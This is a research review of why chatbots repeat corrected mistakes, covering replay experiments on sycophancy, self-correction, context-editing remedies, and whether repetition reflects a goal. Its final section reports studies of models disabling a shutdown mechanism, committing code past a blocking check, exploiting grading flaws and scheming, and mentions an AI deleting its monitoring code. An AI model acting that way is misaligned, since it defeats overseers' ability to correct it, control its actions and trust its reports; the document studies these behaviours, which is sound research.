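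A related bias appears when researchers ask models how sure they are. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six models with public weights expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

### When the earlier answer is a worked solution

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this case with Qwen3.5-27B and four-option questions from many academic subjects. The model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning and chose an option. In a new context, it read a note such as "Another participant says the answer is B." Some notes included an argument, which was false if the note named a wrong option.

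Ni put the text of the model's first solution before the note, either as the model's own previous turn or as "another participant's worked solution". The table gives the results for 100 borderline questions, which the model had answered correctly in three to five of seven preliminary runs. Each question was asked with three different orders of the options. The middle columns cover first answers that were right, and the last two cover first answers that were wrong.

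| What comes before the note | Right answers lost after a bare wrong note | Right answers lost after a wrong note with an argument | Wrong answers fixed by a bare correct note | Wrong answers fixed by a correct note with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The first solution, as the model's own | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The first solution, as another participant's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
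| Only the chosen letter, as the model's own | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

When the earlier answer was right, labeling it as the model's own or another participant's made no detectable difference. Ni adjusted for how often the model changed its answer without any note, then calculated how much seeing the solution reduced the note's effect. For wrong notes without an argument, the reduction was 22.3 percentage points when the solution was labeled as the model's own and 22.2 when it was labeled as another participant's. For notes with a false argument, the figures were 16.3 and 15.8. The data can't rule out a difference of about five points between the labels.

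The label may matter when the earlier answer is wrong, which is closer to an apologize-then-repeat loop. A note naming the right option fixed 80.2% of the errors when no solution came before it. It fixed 23.3% when the model's wrong solution was shown as its own and 44.8% when the same solution was shown as someone else's. Part of that gap existed without the note, since the model then fixed 8.5% of its errors when the solution was labeled as its own and 15.7% when it was labeled as someone else's. After Ni's adjustment, showing the solution reduced successful corrections by 40.3 points under the model's own name and by 31.6 points under another's. The margins of error are more than 20 points on either side, so the true difference could be large, zero or in the other direction.

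Two features of the design could also hide an effect of authorship. After each note, the prompt included the question "Do you want to keep or change your answer?", even when the only solution shown was attributed to another participant, so the model may have taken that solution as its own answer. Qwen had also written the text under both labels, so any preference for its own style of reasoning would have affected both versions.

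### Why it matters that wrong answers get the same protection

The same kind of replay that kept Ni's model from accepting wrong notes also kept it from accepting correct ones. A model may therefore keep its answer under pressure because it can identify the right answer, or just because a solution is in its context. If a visible solution protected only right answers, that would suggest the model might be checking its reasoning before keeping the answer.

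This result doesn't distinguish copying from attachment, because neither depends on whether the answer is true. It also comes from questions on which the model was unreliable. A model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will find both persuasive, so it could keep right and wrong answers alike even if it weighed the reasoning. When Gemma could easily check which number was even, it usually dropped the wrong answer.

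Even with its own wrong solution in view, Qwen accepted 71.4% of the correct notes that included an explanation, about three times as many as those without one. This fits the experiments in which detailed feedback fixed more errors than a plain objection.

### Text that the model did not write

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays with eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They always placed the earlier answer in the model's own turn, so the study can't show whether attributing it to someone else would change the result. It can show whether a text makes a model stick to an answer only if the model actually wrote that text.

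In one part, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. For stories on which a model's verdict varied, the researchers put its less common verdict in the context and asked again without raising any objection. If the model had ignored that verdict, it would have switched to its more common one 79% of the time. With only the verdict in the context, it switched about 42% of the time. Adding a justification that the model had written on request reduced this to about 31%, and adding the text it had originally written for that verdict reduced it to about 33%. On average, models were no more likely to keep the verdict when shown their original text than when shown a justification written on request, although individual models differed widely.

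Most models did not defend an answer just because they had given it. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite view, nine of ten models gave up their less common verdict 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than they did without that remark. They mostly returned to the verdict they would normally have given, whereas attachment to their own answers should have made them defend the rare ones too. This suggests that a slip is easier to correct than an error with strong support in the weights.

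Of the ten models, only Claude Opus 5 kept its less common verdicts. GPT-6 Astra, tested separately, also kept them. It changed such a verdict once across 1,100 replays in which the user stated an opinion, agreed or said nothing. Attachment to its own earlier answers would produce this result, but so would a strong tendency to follow whatever appears in the model's own turn.

A second set of tests used arithmetic problems with clear right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to track two counters through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one of them ended above a given number. The researchers put a full calculation, written by a script, in the model's turn. Objections then raised the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the turn contained just the final value and the answer.

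The model corrected a wrong answer less often when it followed from a calculation with one corrupted round than when it came without any working. The difference was 29.2 points after "I don't think your answer is right" and 41.1 points after "Are you sure?". A script wrote the calculation, so the effect can't depend on the model having written it. The drafts in *Contextual Drag* support the same point, since many came from other models and still lowered accuracy.

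Protection was weaker for the corrupted calculation, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 still corrected in 57% of replies to the first objection and 38% of replies to the second. It abandoned the true calculation in only 6% and 4%. The model could check the calculation, unlike many of the borderline questions. When Huang and Zhang repeated the test on new programs, the corrupted working again protected Sonnet's wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, became more likely to give up a wrong answer that came with working when the user stated the opposite answer.

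### Errors that models correct for a user

Some experiments compare how well models catch the same error in their own text and in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted errors either into a model's reply or into the user's message. They ranged from "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1 to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message).

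Across 14 models with public weights, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning the correction rate was 64.5% lower for errors in a model's own reply than for the same errors in a user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of them in its own reply.

The position of the error changed along with its apparent author. The model had to interrupt an unfinished reply to correct its own error, whereas an error in a user's message came just before the model's turn to respond. Adding the word "Wait" to the unfinished reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error still appeared as the model's own. This is hard to explain if models firmly defend what they have said. Tsui suggests that models seldom start a correction unprompted because the human-written examples in their training mostly contain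 flawless answers. In a loop, the user has already prompted a correction by objecting, so this obstacle may matter less.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to check their work. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's private reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user message, tool output or a memory note. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, models explicitly rejected the claim more often than when it appeared only in the reasoning, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The extra copy alone doesn't explain the increase, because in a control test, repeating the claim inside the reasoning helped much less than repeating it in a memory note.

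The final answers barely improved, because the models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which is the reverse of an apologize-then-repeat loop. An outside label can therefore make a model more likely to call a claim wrong without making its final answer more accurate.

Another of their tests did find a large effect on answers. On math problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, it adopted a wrong value 83% of the time when the value appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% when the value came from outside. The model may treat a value in its reasoning as a finished step to build on, so the difference could come from the value's place in the calculation as well as from its apparent author.

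### A possible reconciliation

Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing an earlier answer had no effect when it was attributed to another author, while Ni found that a right answer was still protected when attributed to another author. The results may differ because an author label matters most when the earlier text gives no reasons, but none of these studies tested this directly.

When the earlier answer is a single letter, such as "b", the model has little to go on except who chose it. The letter predicts the model's next answer much better if the model itself chose it than if an unknown model did. A worked solution, such as "March has 30 days, so 27 days remain after 3 March, and 27 plus 17 is 44", also contains steps that the model can follow or copy, so it could mislead the model even if the context attributes it to someone else.

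Some of Ni's other results point the same way. When the context contained just the chosen letter, the model lost 30.9% of its right answers after a wrong note with an argument if the letter was its own, and 40.3% if it belonged to another participant. The second figure is almost the same as with no earlier answer. But about a fifth of the outputs with another participant's letter ran out of space before giving an answer, enough that they could erase or reverse the difference. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also fits, since it reports a large effect of authorship on single wrong values.

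Other results fit less well. Many of the errors in Tsui's study appeared in full solutions, and models still corrected them far less often when the errors were in their own replies. In Ni's study, before the adjustment, models given a correct note fixed about twice as many wrong solutions when the solutions appeared under another participant's name as when they appeared under the model's own. Position or chance could explain these gaps, but so could a real effect of authorship that depends on whether the answer is wrong.

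The conflict might also have nothing to do with reasons. Gemma gave its final letter immediately, while Qwen wrote a short explanation first and could reuse parts of the earlier solution. The two models may also respond differently to labels. To change the apparent author, Kumaran and colleagues seem to have left the letter in the model's turn and changed only the description that followed, whereas Ni moved the solution into the user's message.

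An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving several models the same questions and varying four things independently: whether the earlier text is a bare answer or a worked solution, whether the prompt attributes it to the model or to another assistant, whether it appears in the model's turn or the user's message, and whether it is right or wrong. That makes 16 versions of each question. The prompt would have to describe the model and the other assistant as equally accurate, and avoid the phrase "your answer" in the final request.

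If the reconciliation is correct, changing the stated author should matter much more for bare answers than for worked solutions, wherever the text appears. If attachment is responsible, the change should affect worked solutions too. If the chat format is responsible, moving the text between turns should change the results even when the stated author stays the same. Adding solutions that another model actually wrote would show whether style matters, and asking each question in a fresh conversation would provide a baseline.

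## What stops the repetition, and what that shows about its cause

Remedies can also test explanations of the loop. Starting a new conversation should stop the mistake if the model was copying it from earlier in the conversation, but not if the error is stored in the model. If the error is stored, blocking the old wording should only change the form of the mistake. If the model lacks a fact or a skill, only new information or a more capable model should help. Few remedies isolate a single explanation, because most change several things about the context at once.

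### Removing the model's earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and removed most of what the chatbot had said. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message with the full history and with shortened versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better. The table shows how many models' answers stayed about as good, by a fairly lenient standard, when the history was shortened.

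| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with answers about as good |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| The latest exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| The user's messages only | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

Earlier replies often matter little because people use one chat for several purposes. About 36% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. The table therefore shows that deleting old replies is often harmless, but it doesn't show that doing so stops a loop.

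The study also looked for errors and habits that carried over from one reply to the next. An AI labeler found them in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data analysis method, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a UMAP setting that caused a bug when its earlier program was in view, but wrote correct code without it.

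Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with the same amount of unrelated text and had GPT-5.2 answer 96 of the flagged messages again. The labeler found no carried-over errors in the new answers. This result fits copying better than a general weakness with long contexts, but it was close to guaranteed, since a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer in its context. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

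Math problems with known answers provide firmer evidence. When the models received a problem in pieces, as in the experiments by Laban and colleagues, deleting the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy, so those replies must have caused some, but not all, of the loss.

### When the old replies contain something useful

Deleting everything the model wrote can also create a loop. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this on customer-service agents that solve phone problems by running diagnostic commands. Three models earned 68% to 79% of the available score with the full history, and zero without their own earlier turns. Those turns held the only record of the test results, so the agents kept looking up the same information until they ran out of steps. They repeated themselves because they had no record of having acted, not because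 they were copying earlier turns.

The paper proposes a more careful way to edit the history. A separate model writes a new statement of the task from the user's messages alone and checks the assistant's work against it. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with this statement and a note of the work that seemed correct. On 107 database problems that the user revealed in pieces, this raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, while deleting the assistant's replies raised it to 69.2%. But on the phone problems, even the most cautious version of the method scored 7 to 12 points below keeping the full history.

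Ordinary summaries didn't help on the database problems. When a model's summaries of the history were meant only to preserve its content, accuracy was 53.3% with one summarizing step per turn and 47.7% with two. None of 340 such summaries pointed out an error by the assistant. A faithful summary can restate a mistaken reading of the task in new words, so removing the exact wording isn't enough. The summaries that worked well for Huang and colleagues came from ordinary chats, which often contained no serious mistake to pass on.

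The model that restates the task can also be misled by the assistant's earlier replies. In single runs on a small set of difficult coding problems, accuracy was 53% when that model saw only the user's messages and 11% when it also saw the assistant's replies, compared with 16% with no intervention. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had asked for did not close the gap. Similarly, a chatbot asked to review its own conversation for mistakes may start from the same misunderstanding.

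### Finding the turn that went wrong

Some passages do much more harm than others. The same paper tested this by removing 111 passages, one at a time, from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and rerunning the last turn. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only two percentage points. But removing any one of 16 passages moved accuracy up or down by at least 25 points, and chance alone would have produced about nine changes that large. An ideal remedy would delete only the harmful passages.

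*Where Did We Go Wrong?* tests a way to find requirements that an assistant has recorded incorrectly. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m." Several questions later, the assistant proposes a flight, which the user rejects. The method then assigns a probability to every flight the user might still want, using everything recorded so far and allowing for the chance that some of it is wrong. It scores each recorded requirement by adding up the probabilities of the flights that the requirement rules out. If the flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.8, "before 6 p.m." gets a score of 0.8, which marks it as a likely error. The method deletes requirements with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

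The researchers tried this in guessing games, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the assistant and the user. With this method, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more interactions after a first wrong guess to find the answer, compared with 20.2 when it checked its latest conclusions first and 41.8 when it started over. Starting over throws away everything the assistant had understood correctly and can lead to the same failure again.

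Llama was much worse than the method at finding its own misinterpretations. When the software checked possible misinterpretations with the user one by one, reaching the answer took 41% less effort with the method's ranking than with Llama's. But the method needs a complete list of what the user might want, which exists for flights but not for most chats. The test also relied on a simulated user whose replies to these checks were always reliable.

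### Six ways to record a failed command

Gumaan made the most direct comparison of remedies by running Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks with six versions of the harness. The model used greedy decoding and had up to six steps per task. A run counted as a loop if the model used all its steps and repeated an action.

| How the harness handled a failure | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
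|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the command and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Described the failure without quoting the command | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Recorded everything but blocked the failed command | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Described the failure and blocked the command | 7% | 4% | 33% |

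A description might say that a calendar command failed because one of its arguments had the wrong format. In the log-probability tests on six models, descriptions like this removed 76% of the increase that the usual record caused. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the two models tested with it. The benefit must therefore come from leaving out the command, not from explaining the failure, which is strong evidence for copying. In the 24 tasks, where the model made its own mistakes, the fall from 31% to 16% is consistent with this but could be due to chance.

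The software blocks a failed command only at its last token, so the model can still write a corrected command that begins the same way. Exact repeats nearly disappeared, but the model solved no more tasks than before. In one task it had converted 88 kilometers to miles and tried to save the result with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the tool couldn't read. With the usual record and no blocking, it wrote the same command five times. When the command was blocked, it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the mistake remained but no longer counted as an exact repeat.

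Stored errors also played a part. When the harness both described the failure and blocked the command, it still had to block the model's attempts, though about half as often as with the full record. The model was generating the failed command again without having it in its context.

As in the log-probability tests, the instruction not to repeat failed commands had no clear effect on repetition. The drop from 31% to 24% could easily be due to chance. But the model solved more tasks and wrote less text with the instruction. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

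None of the harnesses that removed or blocked the failed command solved more tasks than the standard one. The paper's discussion states at one point that describing failures raised success, but its results show a fall from 42% to 33%, a difference of two tasks. Another problem was that in 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting, when it needed to issue a command.

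### Why a clean start can bring the same error back

Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. Deletion restores the exact context that produced the failure, and greedy decoding gives the same output for the same context, so the increase is not evidence against copying.

Gumaan's figure of 80% is about what we would expect if every retry produced the same command. If the model failed at the first step, it would write the same bad command six times, and five of the six (83%) would be repeats. If it got the first step right and failed at the second, four of its five failures (80%) would be repeats. As with Tran's fresh chats, we can infer little from this result about how strongly the model preferred its answer.

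Asking the same question in a few new chats can help a user tell whether a chatbot's tendency to give a particular answer is weak or strong, because most chatbots sample their answers. Suppose a chatbot answers "44 days" in 60% of new chats. The chance of getting that answer in all five of five new chats is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it gives that answer in 98% of new chats, the chance is about 90%.

Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure needs to differ from the context before it, and that the difference should not be the failed action itself. In the date example, a new chat that begins with "March has 31 days" meets both conditions. A new chat that repeats the original question would avoid the mistake only by chance, and one that begins with "Don't say 44 days" puts the old answer back into the context.

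### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tried to repair the context instead of emptying it. In one version, the model revised the wrong draft before using it. In another, the model wrote a general plan without looking at the draft, then kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-32B on two tasks. None of these prompts asked the model to check the draft while writing its final solution.

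| What the model had when it wrote its solution | Science questions (GPQA) | Code reasoning (CRUXEval-I) |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 57.6 | 75.8 |
| A wrong draft | 22.7 | 54.0 |
| The draft after revision | 27.0 | 65.4 |
| The draft after filtering | 58.4 | 62.9 |

Filtering restored the full score on the science questions, while revision hardly helped. On code reasoning, revision did slightly better, but neither method restored the full score. Revision may be less reliable because the model reads the incorrect draft while rewriting it, so the draft can also cause errors in the rewrite.

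Filtering removed bad steps, but it also gave the model a partial clean start, because the plan was based on the problem without the draft. Its success therefore doesn't show that removing bad steps was enough. Both methods at least double the computation, which grows further with the number of drafts.

### Training models to drop an earlier answer

Some of the models in *Contextual Drag* rejected a draft and then produced a similar solution. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a draft. In 40,000 of the training examples, the draft is wrong, and the model checks it, declares it incorrect, and solves the problem without mentioning the draft again. In another 40,000, the draft is correct, and the model confirms it and reuses its answer.

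After training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% for the original model with no draft. On three other sets of contest problems, the gains were only two to seven percentage points. In the AIME runs where the model had rejected the draft, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 52.9%. This suggests that noticing an error and setting it aside are different skills, and that training can improve the second.

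The training also made the model noticeably worse at using correct drafts, even though half of its examples had shown it how to reuse them. A chatbot trained this way might escape more loops but also discard more good work when a user asks for a small change.

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the context during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching the correct final answer. In misleading contexts, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained the same way without planted errors. Planting errors during preference training improved performance by 34% to 35%. Nothing marked the planted answers as wrong, so the models had to learn when to disregard them. The gains show that how strongly an earlier answer influences a model depends partly on training, though the models tested had only two to four billion parameters.

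Both methods need problems with known answers. Wan and colleagues avoided this requirement in their work on agents. At each step, they had the model choose one action with the full history and another with only the recent part. They then trained it to prefer the second action, without checking which was better. After training, Qwen3-8B's average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0 over eight environments, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. Training a model to prefer short-history actions is therefore not a reliable remedy.

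Deleting old rounds from the history worked better than the training did. Wan and colleagues let the history grow to 12 rounds, then deleted all but the latest one. Without any training, this raised Qwen's average from 54.4 to 68.9 and Llama's from 48.3 to 59.2. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds did not raise Qwen's average further, so the benefit seems to come mostly from removing the old rounds.

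This need not conflict with Gumaan's result for deleted attempts. Wan's agents still saw the latest round after each cut, so they rarely faced exactly the same context twice. Even when they did, they could choose differently because they sampled their actions at a temperature of 0.8.

### Handing the problem to another model

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tests a remedy that leaves the history in place and switches models. The agent normally runs on Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. If Jev is about to take the same action for the third time in the same observed situation, a large language model takes over for up to two actions before Jev resumes.

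One task was to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev put in a tomato that it hadn't cooled, then kept opening, examining and closing the microwave. After the larger model opened the door and took the tomato out, Jev finished the task at step 34. Without that help, Jev was still looping when it reached the 100-step limit.

In MapReader, a text game about navigating to places and fetching objects, Jev solved 39% of the tasks alone. Blocking repeated actions raised this to 62%, and brief help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model, raised it to 97%. Yet blocking prevented more of the repetition, leaving about 40 excess repeats across 100 tasks, compared with 282 when the larger model helped. In the tasks that blocking couldn't rescue, the main problem was the lack of a plan rather than repetition.

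The larger model could still stop repeating itself when given the same record of repeated actions, so such a record doesn't keep every model in a loop. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because Jev doesn't write replies and nobody corrects it in words. In the tests by Pipis and colleagues, however, a stronger model that took over a long reasoning loop stayed in it.

The timing of the larger model's help also mattered. In MapReader, success was 99% when Yu and colleagues brought in the larger model in response to a loop, but 74% when they brought it in at random moments for about the same total number of actions. Part of that gap may come from how long the larger model stayed in control each time, since the random version let it take only one action at a time.

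Brief help also cost less than using the larger model throughout. Averaged over seven larger models, it cut the cost per task by between 31% and 71%, depending on the game. Success was almost the same in two games but ten points lower in a cooking game, where a mistake can ruin an ingredient for good. With GPT-6 Astra as the helper, all 17 failures in 100 cooking games followed an irreversible action by Jev, so a system that waits for a loop before calling the helper will be too late to prevent them.

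### Choosing a remedy

No single cause explains all of these results, so the best remedy depends on which cause is likely.

| Likely cause | What the user sees | What tends to help | What tends not to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The error is common in the old chat and rare in new ones | A new chat, or a description of the failure that leaves out the old answer | Further objections in the same chat, or an instruction not to repeat the answer |
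| Stored error | The same error appears in most new chats | The correct answer, a reliable source, a calculator or another model | Repeating the same question, or banning the old wording |
| Missing information or skill | The answers change but are still wrong | The missing facts, test results, complete instructions or a more capable model | Any remedy that only removes or blocks text |

These experiments suggest an order in which a user could try the steps, although the researchers tested them separately and often on small models. A user could reasonably start in the same chat with one specific correction, such as the missing fact or the output of a failed test. This is quick, and for code it can help to keep the failed program in the chat.

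If the same error comes back, starting a new chat is more likely to work than objecting a third or fourth time, because each failed answer adds another copy of the error to the context. The user should put the whole request into one message, including any requirements that came up along the way, and leave out the wrong answer. Users of coding tools such as Claude Code can also clear or condense the history, as Huang and colleagues point out. If the work depends on earlier results, such as a list of files that an agent has already changed, the user should include those too.

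If the model gives the same wrong answer in two or three new chats, the error probably comes from its weights or from something missing in the request. More attempts are unlikely to help much. The user will do better to supply a source, have the model run a calculation with a tool, or ask a different model. For the date question, counting the days on a calendar would also work.

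## Whether the loop is evidence of a goal

These remedies assume the model isn't trying to get around them. If a model aimed to keep its answer, blocking the old wording might only lead it to try something else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about an AI system that deletes the code used to monitor it. A simple filter on destructive commands would be enough if the system had been confused, but a system trying to escape oversight would work around it.

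People naturally read the loop as stubbornness. When a person says, "You're right, March has 31 days," we assume that they have understood and can redo the sum. If they then write 44 again, ignorance no longer seems to explain the mistake, so we suspect that they don't want to change their answer. Psychologists also treat persistence as a sign of motivation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that measures how long people keep trying to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't form a word.

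Neither inference easily applies to a chatbot, which can state the right fact about March without using it in the calculation. Persistence also takes a person time and effort, while a model needs about as much computation to write 44 as to write 45.

### When talk of a goal adds something

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a generous standard for having beliefs and desires. We take what he calls the intentional stance toward something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts something's behavior in many situations, it really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

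Even this standard excludes some things. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but that predicts nothing we didn't already know. Similarly, "the chatbot wants to keep 44" correctly predicts another 44, but we could predict that just from 44 already being in the context. The supposed goal has to predict something that copying and stored errors don't.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue for similar discipline in research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim produced a string of 16 signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". The psychologist Herb Terrace asked whether Nim was forming sentences or had only learned that a flurry of signs brought treats sooner. The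 second explanation doesn't credit Nim with grammar, but it still assumes he wanted an orange, so a simpler account of a behavior need not rule out every goal behind it.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating a null hypothesis (an ordinary explanation that the evidence would have to rule out) and including control conditions to test it. For an apologize-then-repeat loop, the null hypothesis is that some combination of copying and stored errors causes the repetition.

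A striking behavior can come from a genuine goal, but *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) also lists ordinary causes: ambiguous instructions, role-play and learned habits such as finishing the task. In one experiment, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This apparent self-preservation disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math.

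### What each explanation predicts

The table compares three possible explanations for the loop: copying, stored errors, and a goal of keeping the answer. Each row describes a change an experimenter could make before the model answers again.

| Change | Copying | Stored error | Goal of keeping the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old wording but leave enough information to work out the answer | The error becomes rarer | The error stays about as common | The error stays about as common |
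| Start clean | The error becomes rarer | The error returns | The error returns only if the goal existed before the first answer |
| Put a right answer in the context instead of a wrong one | The right answer gets similar protection | Protection depends on which answer the weights favor | The right answer gets similar protection |
| Block the old wording | The model writes near copies or something unrelated | The model expresses the same mistake in other words | The model finds other ways to defend the answer |
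| Change what depends on the answer | Little change | Little change | Repetition rises or falls with the benefit of keeping the answer |

In the date example, the software could replace "There are 44 days" with "Your earlier total was four times eleven". An induction head would then have no "44" to copy, but a model that aimed to keep its answer could still work it out. If the model still answers 44, that alone isn't evidence of a goal, because a stored error would survive both this change and a clean start.

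Equal protection for right and wrong answers isn't evidence of a goal either, since copying also predicts it.

Reaching the same end by different means is better evidence of a goal. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements could have placed the same order. A chatbot that aimed to keep its answer of 44 should be similarly flexible. It might concede that March has 31 days and then argue that the question meant only the full days between the two dates, which does give 44. If the user rejected that reading, it might look for another. A false belief about March wouldn't produce this series of defenses, though it could lead a model to reword 44 as "six weeks and two days," so rewording alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

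The stakes of an error can also be evidence of a goal. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call may be a mistake, so they would want to know whether it keeps happening. Repetition isn't enough evidence with a chatbot, because a stored error also keeps happening. A player with poor eyesight might make bad calls all afternoon, but we would suspect cheating if the bad calls came mainly on important points and always helped the player.

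*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit, or save, its changes. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by committing its changes without fixing the errors. It did this less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, and it never recommended leaving them unfixed when asked about the situation in the third person. The researchers concluded that Kimi had a real tendency to avoid effort.

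Kimi was then given a chance to hide what it had done by choosing a narrow review of its work. It chose the narrow review no more often after a workaround than after an honest fix. This suggests it wasn't knowingly defying the user, although it may have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

Researchers could test whether a loop is evidence of a goal by telling the model in some runs that it will gain points for keeping its answer, and in others that it will lose points. They would need both versions because any mention of stakes might make the model more careful. No published replay experiment appears to have done this.

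### The tests applied to a failed command

One of Gumaan's office agents wrote the same failed command five times while trying to save a distance in miles. A person who did this after repeated error messages would look stubborn.

When Gumaan replaced inserted commands with descriptions of the failure, exact repeats under greedy decoding fell to zero. This is consistent with the model copying commands, but it is weaker evidence against a goal than it seems. The descriptions may not have contained enough information for the model to reconstruct the command, and a count of exact repeats would miss a different command with the same purpose.

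The clean start doesn't favor a goal either, since greedy decoding is enough to explain why the failed commands came back.

Blocking the command is more revealing. Dennett's stockbroker could place the same order with different movements, but this agent changed its command and kept the part that had made it fail. The changes didn't help it complete the task, and it wasn't defending the old command in any obvious way.

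Gumaan did not vary the stakes, but one result comes close to such a test. The command was about equally likely to be repeated whether the message reported success or failure. An agent trying to complete the task would have less reason to repeat a command that had already worked.

Copying and a stored error can explain all of these results, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the explanation. But Gumaan's agent ran on a model with half a billion parameters, and larger models may differ. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the Kimi experiment, reports that frontier models strategically exploited flaws in the grading of their tasks, while weaker models did not. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that as models improve, innocent explanations such as poor comprehension become less plausible for some behaviors. A leading model of late 2026 repeating "44 days" would be more surprising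 than Gumaan's agent repeating its command, but a model that can do the sum could still be copying its earlier answer.

### Attention could also carry out a goal

Finding an induction head behind a repeated answer doesn't prove that the model has no goal. If a language model had goals, its attention heads and neurons would have to implement them, just as nerve cells implement a person's. Similarly, in Dennett's example, the Martians' complete physical account of the stockbroker doesn't make the stockbroker's intention any less real.

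This is a good objection to the claim that the loop is "just attention", but it doesn't affect the tests in the table, which compare patterns of behavior and don't depend on understanding attention. In most of the replay evidence, repetition depends heavily on what text is visible, and there is little sign of a model producing new defenses of the same answer.

Behavior can also hide a goal, because a system may behave well when that serves its purposes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioral tests with attempts to read an agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activity. In the date example, researchers could look for signs that the model planned to reach 44 before it began calculating.

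Such signs may be hard to interpret because their meaning can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish true from false yes-or-no answers using the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They included conversations in which the user had declared "opposite day" in the training examples, so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn which answer the model was expected to give.

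The researchers then replayed conversations that other models had written. In one, the chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this conversation, the classifier now scored false answers to questions on the topic as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

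In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The scores switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. They changed much less when the context contained a science fiction story rather than a conversation in which Gemma had a role. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs.

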